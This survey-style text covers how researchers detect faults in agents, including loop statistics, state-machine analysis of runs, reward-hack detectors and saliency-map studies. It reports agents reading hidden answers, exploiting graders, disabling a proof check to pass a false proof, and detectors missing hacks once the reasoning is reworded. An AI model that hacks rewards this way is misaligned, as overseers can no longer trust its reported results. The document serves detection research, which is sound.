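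An agent can also avoid loops by giving up early. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer 24 per cent of the time, up from 3.6 per cent. A higher learning rate produced the lowest loop rate, 0.7 per cent, but runs lasted only 1.6 steps on average and the success rate dropped to 19.3 per cent, so loop rate alone is a poor basis for choosing between trained versions.

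For the standard version, early stopping explains only part of the fall in repeats. In runs that lasted long enough, the share of repeats among steps 5 to 9 also fell, from 22.3 to 4.1 per cent. On the 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, the original had taken about 13 steps. The trained model succeeded as often, so most of the steps it skipped had evidently been useless.

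The researchers tried a simpler fix, a filter that refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. Among calls that ran, the loop rate fell to 5.7 per cent. But the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as without the filter, and it was no more successful. An observer should therefore record attempted calls as well as those that run.

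The benefits were smaller in unfamiliar settings. A version also trained on loops from other environments reduced the loop rate in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, from 96.5 to 83.5 per cent, but its success rate also fell, from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent. In a web research test, the same version's loop rate fell from 22.4 to 1.2 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

### Runs as state machines

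An agent can loop without repeating a call exactly, for example by alternating between searching and reading while changing the search terms. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for finding such patterns in millions of steps. It assigns each step to a behaviour by matching text patterns, clustering numerical representations of the text, or using a small decision model. Each run then becomes a sequence of behaviours, and the transitions between them form a state machine, much like the cluster summaries of Atari agents.

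Dar applied it to four models checking 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. The models had up to 20 steps to decide whether each warning was real. The collection contains 10,515 runs. The state machines with eight behaviours showed clear patterns. Gemini 3 Pro alternated between locating code and reading code other than the flagged line. Gemini 2.5 Pro often followed one attempt to recover from an error with another attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to consult a tool listing known vulnerability patterns just before deciding.

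A finer version has 29 behaviours. Knowing the current behaviour reduces the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, and also knowing the previous behaviour reduces it by at most another 0.02 bits. A chart of single moves from one behaviour to the next therefore loses little by leaving out the previous behaviour. But with 3.3 bits of uncertainty, the next behaviour is as hard to predict as a choice among about ten equally likely ones, so an unusual move is weak evidence by itself.

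Gemini 3 Pro's back-and-forth between behaviours may be ordinary investigation, since it can read different code each time. A separate analysis counted calls that agents repeated unchanged after the same call had failed or already returned an answer. Claude made 2.6 of these per 1,000 steps, DeepSeek-R1 made 10.5, Gemini 3 Pro made 11.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 11.4. These are lower bounds, because the system categorised only the 5 per cent of sampled steps that looked most like mistakes.

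The task affected behaviour more than the choice of model did. Two models working on the same warning scored 0.58 for similarity, where 1 means an identical mix of behaviours, while one model working on two warnings scored 0.29. Models that reached opposite verdicts investigated in almost the same way as models that agreed. The state machines can show wasted effort, but they would seldom show which verdict was wrong.

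The tools caused some repeated patterns. Users of Dar's system noticed a cluster of searches that found nothing and traced it to a search tool that wrongly reported no match for valid search patterns. Another cluster contained thousands of steps in which agents looked up the same unchanging fact. The agents looked it up again in each run, so the waste became visible only when someone compared many runs.

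### Reward hacking without repetition

Most of these loops are closer to policy bugs than to reward hacking, because repeating a call and getting the same result usually doesn't bring the agent closer to success. A coding agent can hack its reward without repeating a call, for example by opening a file of hidden answers once and copying them. Detectors for reward hacking therefore analyse the whole run.

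#### Comparing several runs

It is easier to judge whether a run is suspicious when there are other runs to compare it with. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this with 517 coding runs, 249 of them harmless. A language model wrote the runs, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and software engineers checked them. Other language models then looked for hacks, reading the runs one at a time or in groups of up to ten.

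The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hacked and harmless runs) of 45 per cent on single runs and 63 per cent on groups. The single-run result is poor, since random guessing would score about 50 per cent on a set this evenly split. Detectors can score this low by flagging too few runs. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never flagged a harmless run when judging single runs, but it missed most of the hacks.

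The detectors also identified the type of hack more accurately when more of the runs in the group were harmless. The harmless runs seem to act as a reference, as a trusted policy does for game-playing agents.

#### A small trained detector

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network on runs from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of computer terminal tasks. The agents in the hacked runs had received instructions to cheat. The collection's creators removed those instructions from the text, and Belenky and colleagues discarded 1,246 hacked runs that still seemed to mention them.

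Their network turns each run into a list of 128 numbers. Two runs get similar lists if they match on three labels: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked, and whether someone had told it to hack. A simple classifier then estimates from the list whether the run is a hack. On 690 runs from new tasks, the classifier scored a randomly chosen hacked run above a randomly chosen clean one 94.7 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.947). With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of clean runs, it caught 83 per cent of hacks.

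Even with this accuracy, the detector would raise many false alarms where hacking is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs were hacks, it would catch about 83 and wrongly flag 495 clean runs, so only one alarm in seven would be correct.

The network depended heavily on the agent's written reasoning. A version trained only on the task description, tool calls and terminal output had an AUC of 0.763 and caught 23 per cent of hacks at the same false alarm rate. When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 detected hacks, without changing the commands, the network no longer detected seven of them.

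Belenky and colleagues also deleted one action at a time to see how much the hack score changed. The first fifth of the hacked runs accounted for about 54 per cent of the total effect. The agents typically inspected the grading program first and exploited it later. This early signal may partly reflect the set-up, since the agents had instructions to cheat from the start. An agent that cheats only after an honest attempt fails might not show this signal.

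#### When the transcript may not be enough

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from outside the transcript. Its system records which files an agent could reach, what entered the grading process and where the reward came from. The test collection contains 456 human-labelled runs, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and includes both naturally occurring hacks and hacks that researchers elicited. About 69 per cent of the labelled runs contain a hack, which typically begins midway through the run, after legitimate work.

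The system was 96 per cent accurate at distinguishing agents that had used an exploit from those that only had one available. A detector that saw only the transcript was 36 per cent accurate, which seems hard to reconcile with the small network's results.

### Why the detectors disagree

Part of the gap comes from the measures. AUC shows how well a detector ranks runs, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold for flagging a run. If the transcript detector in Zheng and colleagues' test gave only yes-or-no answers, always answering "no" would have scored about 31 per cent and always answering "yes" about 69. A score of 36 per cent could then mean that it missed most hacks. Their own system has four possible verdicts: no problem found, exploit available, exploit used, and not enough evidence. If the transcript detector also had to choose among these four, 36 per cent would be less surprising.

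Differences in the data probably matter more. Terminal-Wrench includes results from language models that judged the same hacked runs in three forms. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, they caught 82 per cent of hacks when they could see the instruction to cheat, 62 per cent when only the agent's edited reasoning remained, and 44 per cent when the reasoning was removed too. The hacks and their labels didn't change, so the drop came from how explicit the plan was in the text. The subtler hacks in Deshpande and colleagues' collection also produced low scores, though people could recognise them from the text.

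The labels differ as well. Terminal-Wrench labels a run as a hack if an exploit earned the reward. Zheng and colleagues trace each exploit through the steps that led to the score, so they can separate failed attempts from successful ones. In one of their examples, an agent proving a theorem tried to tamper with stored build files and then abandoned the attempt. A transcript detector could reasonably flag that attempt, even though it did not affect the result.

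In the same run, the agent also submitted a file that switched off a check in the proof software, and the grader accepted the false proof. The transcript shows the edit, but a reviewer needs the grading record to confirm that the altered file affected the score.

In another example, an agent downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. The grading record looks normal, and the evidence is the download. To flag it, a detector needs the information that those files were off limits, which may not appear in either the transcript or the grading record. Missing grading information therefore explains only some of the errors.

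None of the three studies tested its detector on another study's runs, so the size of each effect is unknown. A direct test would give one detector the 456 labelled runs twice, with and without the grading records, and score both sets of answers against the same labels. Running the small network on those transcripts would also show whether it recognises hacks by agents that were not told to cheat.

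## From a suspicious pattern to a fault

Anyone who infers a fault from an unusual visit record relies on four premises:

1. The fault changes where the agent goes.
2. The change appears as long stays or repeated visits.
3. The state abstraction preserves the change.
4. Intended behaviour seldom produces the same pattern.

Each premise has counterexamples. Some of them cause an observer to miss faults, and others cause false alarms.

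### Faults that leave the agent's path unchanged

An agent can take the right actions for the wrong reasons. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, deliberately built such agents. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games, whose brightness showed which action an expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's action from these frames. They trained a control group the same way but with random hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself.

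Training stopped after three million frames, when every agent scored at least as well as the human baseline. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

Saliency maps did separate them. To make one, the researchers blurred a small patch of the frame and measured how much the network's output changed. If $I$ is the original frame, $I'$ is the frame with a blur around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of scores that the network gives to the actions, the saliency of that patch is

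$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\rVert^2$$

In all three games, the maps showed a clear difference between the agents that used the hints and the controls.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students clips of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. From ordinary video, 15 chose the agent that relied on hints, 11 chose the control and 5 could not tell. With saliency maps, 8 chose the agent that relied on hints, 18 chose the control and 5 could not tell. The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the right agent.

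These agents learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the researchers judged their play by eye instead of counting visits. Visit counts would probably not have helped much, since both groups were copying the same expert.

#### Later tests of saliency maps

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can have the same kind of fault. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained on Pong relied on the opponent's paddle to position their own. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 99 per cent. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents did no better than random play.

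Saliency maps did not reveal the problem here because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as we would expect for an agent that follows the ball. The maps had worked for hint pixels because a sound policy has no reason to use those pixels, but a sound Pong policy may well use the opponent's position.

Researchers seldom check what they infer from saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents that cited saliency maps, and only three of those claims had further experimental evidence. They also tested the popular idea that Breakout agents aim at tunnels in the bricks. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but when they moved the tunnel, the highlighting did not reliably move with it.

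*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) combines saliency maps with changes to the game. The study added up the saliency of each object and tracked its share during training. In Breakout, agents trained with three algorithms all reached about 400 points. Those trained with QR-DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, ended with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO agents. Changing the colour of the bricks ruined the QR-DQN agents' play and hardly affected the others. Beylier and colleagues say that saliency shares alone cannot show whether a policy uses a feature, so they also tested behaviour.

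Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed 15 Atari games in ways they expected would rarely make them harder for people. In Freeway, for example, they stopped the cars that the chicken has to avoid. Human scores rose in 13 of the games, but the performance of IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms they tested, fell by more than half in 10. The researchers argue that only altering the environment can explicitly expose the shortcuts that agents have learned. However, a lower score doesn't show which shortcut an agent learned, and the agent may have done worse only because the images were unfamiliar.

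#### What a harmless shortcut costs

One argument for using visit records is that a fault with no effect on visits does no immediate harm. Policies with identical state-action occupancies earn the same true return and the same proxy return if both rewards depend only on the state and action.

An agent that relies on hints is harmless while the hints remain. If removing them lowers its true return, its state-action occupancy must change too. An observer can therefore look for hidden shortcuts by recording the agent's state-action visits in altered versions of the environment. This argument holds only for state-action occupancy, because a boat that laps the wrong way has the same state counts as one that races properly.

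### Changes that are not stays or returns

A fault can change an agent's path without making it linger. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes several attempts to create a flawed agent for Space Invaders, a game in which a ship shoots at rows of aliens and can shelter behind barriers. Each attempt hid something different from the agent:

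- Without the bullets, the agent hid under the barriers for most of the game.
- Without half of the screen, it played only in the half it could see.
- Without the barriers, its play did not change, because it learned where they were.
- Without its own ship, it scored almost as well as a normal agent, and people could not identify the flaw by watching.

A search for long stays should find the agent that hid under the barriers. The agent that used only half of the screen would be easier to detect by looking for places it never visited. One-off exploits, such as jumping off a cliff to avoid penalties, produce no long stay.

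An observer can add measures for missing visits, early endings and the reward earned in each region, but each new measure makes a false alarm more likely. If five independent measures each flag 5 per cent of fault-free regions, about 23 per cent of them will have at least one flag.

### Abstractions that hide the change

Merging states can hide a difference between an agent and a reference policy. Suppose the agent spends 30 per cent of its time at a locked door and 10 per cent at an open door beside it, while the reference policy does the reverse. If the observer counts both doors as one region, each policy spends 40 per cent of its time there.

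Merging cannot create a difference in occupancy, however. For any merged region $B$,

$$\left|\sum_{s \in B}\left(\mu_\pi(s) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s)\right)\right| \leq \sum_{s \in B}\left|\mu_\pi(s) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s)\right|$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the occupancies of the agent and the reference. If the two policies differ at the coarse level by more than chance, they also differ at the fine level.

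Long stays and revisits don't have this guarantee, as the straight walk down a corridor showed, so an observer should check any long stay at a finer resolution.

### Good behaviour that looks suspicious

Waiting, balancing and foraging can all look like faults. A cart that balances a pole perfectly may spend a whole episode in almost the same state, and the ForageWorld agents had good reason to return to food patches.

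Waiting is harder to judge because it can be correct for a while and then become a fault. A car on a slip road should wait for a gap in the traffic, but not indefinitely, as the car in Pan and colleagues' simulation did. If a safe gap appears with probability 0.1 at each step, a car that takes the first gap has only a 0.2 per cent chance of waiting more than 60 steps. In heavier traffic, with a probability of 0.02, the chance is 30 per cent. A wait of more than 60 steps is therefore strong evidence of a fault on a quiet road but weak evidence on a busy one.

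Comparing the agent with a competent reference policy in the same conditions removes many of these false alarms, because the reference also waits, balances and forages.

### How many flags are faults

Good behaviour can cause most of the alarms even if it seldom looks suspicious, because there is usually much more of it than faulty behaviour. Suppose 10 of 1,000 regions are faulty, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the faulty regions and 5 per cent of the sound ones. On average, it flags 9 faulty regions and 49.5 sound ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged regions are faulty.

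The same calculation in odds shows how much the observer learns from a flag:

$$\frac{10}{990} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx 0.18$$

Before the flag, the odds of a fault are 1 to 99. The flag multiplies them by 18, to about 1 to 5.5, so a flagged region is still more likely to be sound than faulty.

Catching all ten faults would raise the share of correct flags only from 15 to 17 per cent. To make half of the flags correct, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5 to about 0.9 per cent. If a second, independent check had the original error rates, 77 per cent of the regions that failed both checks would be faulty. Two measures based on the same visits are unlikely to be independent, so the second check should use different evidence.

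Real faults can be much rarer than 1 in 100. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes the training of a language-model agent, reports four confirmed cases of reward hacking in an audit of 4,352 trajectories. Safeguards against hacking were already in place. If a detector with the same error rates had searched those trajectories, fewer than 2 per cent of its flags would have been correct. All four cases came from repeated attempts at one task, so a reviewer could have examined them together.

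To do this calculation for a real detector, an observer needs its error rates. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes building known reward hacks into environments so that a program can check whether an agent used one. Researchers could then measure how many of these hacks a detector catches. But the result may depend heavily on which faults the researchers plant, as the Space Invaders agents show.

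An alarm from a poor detector can even be evidence against a fault. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a language model read agents' transcripts and gave yes-or-no answers. It flagged 35 per cent of the reward hacks and 62.5 per cent of the legitimate runs, so a flag would multiply the odds of a hack by $0.35/0.625$, or 0.56.

### From a flag to a diagnosis

The following checks help explain a flag, starting with those that usually take the least effort. A *reward fault* here means the reward favours behaviour the designers do not want.

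| Check | Policy bug | Reward fault | False alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare reward with task progress in the region | Both are low | Reward is high but progress is low | Progress is normal, or a pause helps later |
| Restart the agent there | It usually stays stuck | It usually stays or comes back | It leaves and completes the task, or staying is the task |
| Force different actions | Return and progress both rise | Progress rises but return falls | Neither improves |
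| Correct the reward and retrain | The pattern may remain | The pattern should disappear | There is nothing to correct |
| Ask people who know the task | They do not want the behaviour | They do not want the behaviour | They want it or do not mind it |

#### Reward and progress

The observer should measure progress separately from the reward, for example by counting laps or recording the highest floor reached. Delfosse and colleagues found that ordinary agents in Kangaroo scored fairly well without completing a level, which suggests a reward fault. If reward and progress are both low, the observer should also look at what happens after the stay, because a car waiting sensibly for a gap makes no progress until it moves.

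#### Restarting the agent

A restart should restore the whole state, including any memory inside the policy. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this for language-model agents in an online shop's simulated back office. Its program repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original exactly before changing anything.

Many failures do not recur. Of 124 failed runs that Canale and Soulis tested again, 78 counted as systematic, meaning the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task. Similarly, if an agent soon leaves a region in nearly every restart, the original long stay was probably due to chance. If it stays every time, the region is either a trap or where the agent should be, as with a pendulum held upright.

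#### Changing the action

To find out whether an action matters, Canale and Soulis replace it and let the same agent continue. They also repeat the original action from the same state, as a *placebo*, because the agent might succeed on a second try anyway. The effect of changing action $a_t$ to $a'$ is the difference between the two success rates over $k$ continuations:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(a') - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(a_t)$$

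Here $Y_j$ is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. If an agent escapes from a corner in 80 per cent of runs after a forced left turn and in 30 per cent after its usual action, the turn raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. With the five continuations per action that Canale and Soulis use, the standard error of that difference would be about 27 points. With 100 it would be about 6, so diagnosing a single region takes many more than five continuations per action.

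An agent may make its mistake before it reaches the place where it gets stuck. Canale and Soulis asked language models to choose which action to change, and one strong model's repairs were 17.1 points less effective when it had to change the last action instead of choosing one. An observer who finds no useful change inside a region should try earlier steps. Breaking some loops also takes several forced actions. For example, a boat that shuffles on an arrow may turn back after a single forced step forwards.

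The observer should record both return and progress after the change. If the agent's return rises, as it did when Remman and Lekkas forced different actions in Mountain Car, the original policy missed available reward. If progress improves but return falls, that indicates a reward fault. In the slip-road example, forcing the car to merge should get its passengers moving but lower the average traffic speed, which was the proxy reward.

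#### Changing the reward or the training levels

Retraining takes the most computation but can test a proposed cause directly. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the joey, their retrained Kangaroo agents completed the level every time. This result alone doesn't prove that the original reward was faulty, because extra reward can also help an agent that explored badly. Proving the fault also requires evidence that punching monkeys earned more under the original reward than climbing to the joey.

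Greydanus and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for partly trained agents in Ms. Pac-Man that did not track the ghosts. They noticed that being caught earned zero reward rather than a penalty. But a caught agent loses the chance to collect more points, so it already had some reason to avoid ghosts. Retraining with a penalty would test their explanation, but they do not report doing this.

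If new training levels fix the behaviour without a change to the reward, the agent had probably learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in the last fifth of each level. These agents reached coins placed anywhere in the level.

### What the designers wanted

Visit records do not show what the designers intended. For any deterministic policy, we can write a reward that gives 1 point whenever the agent takes the action that policy would choose and 0 otherwise. The policy is then the best possible. If we change the 1 to −1, the same policy becomes the worst possible, but its visits stay the same, so they cannot show which reward is closer to what the designers want.

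State visits can also leave the agent's own goal unclear. In the CoinRun experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's visits in those levels fit both the goal of collecting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. Even when the coin is moved and the agent runs past it, this is a failure only because the designers wanted the agent to collect it.

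People who know the task can supply this information, but they may still misjudge the cause of the behaviour, as the students watching Breakout did. The observer should ask them what the agent ought to do in the situation before revealing its reward or the detector's result, and should ask about causes separately. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gives one way to organise the questions about causes. In its study, thirteen graduate students looked for the event that triggered a planted change in a simulated driver's behaviour, ruling out explanations and proposing new ones in separate stages. The observer can then test a proposed cause by restarting the agent with and without that event.
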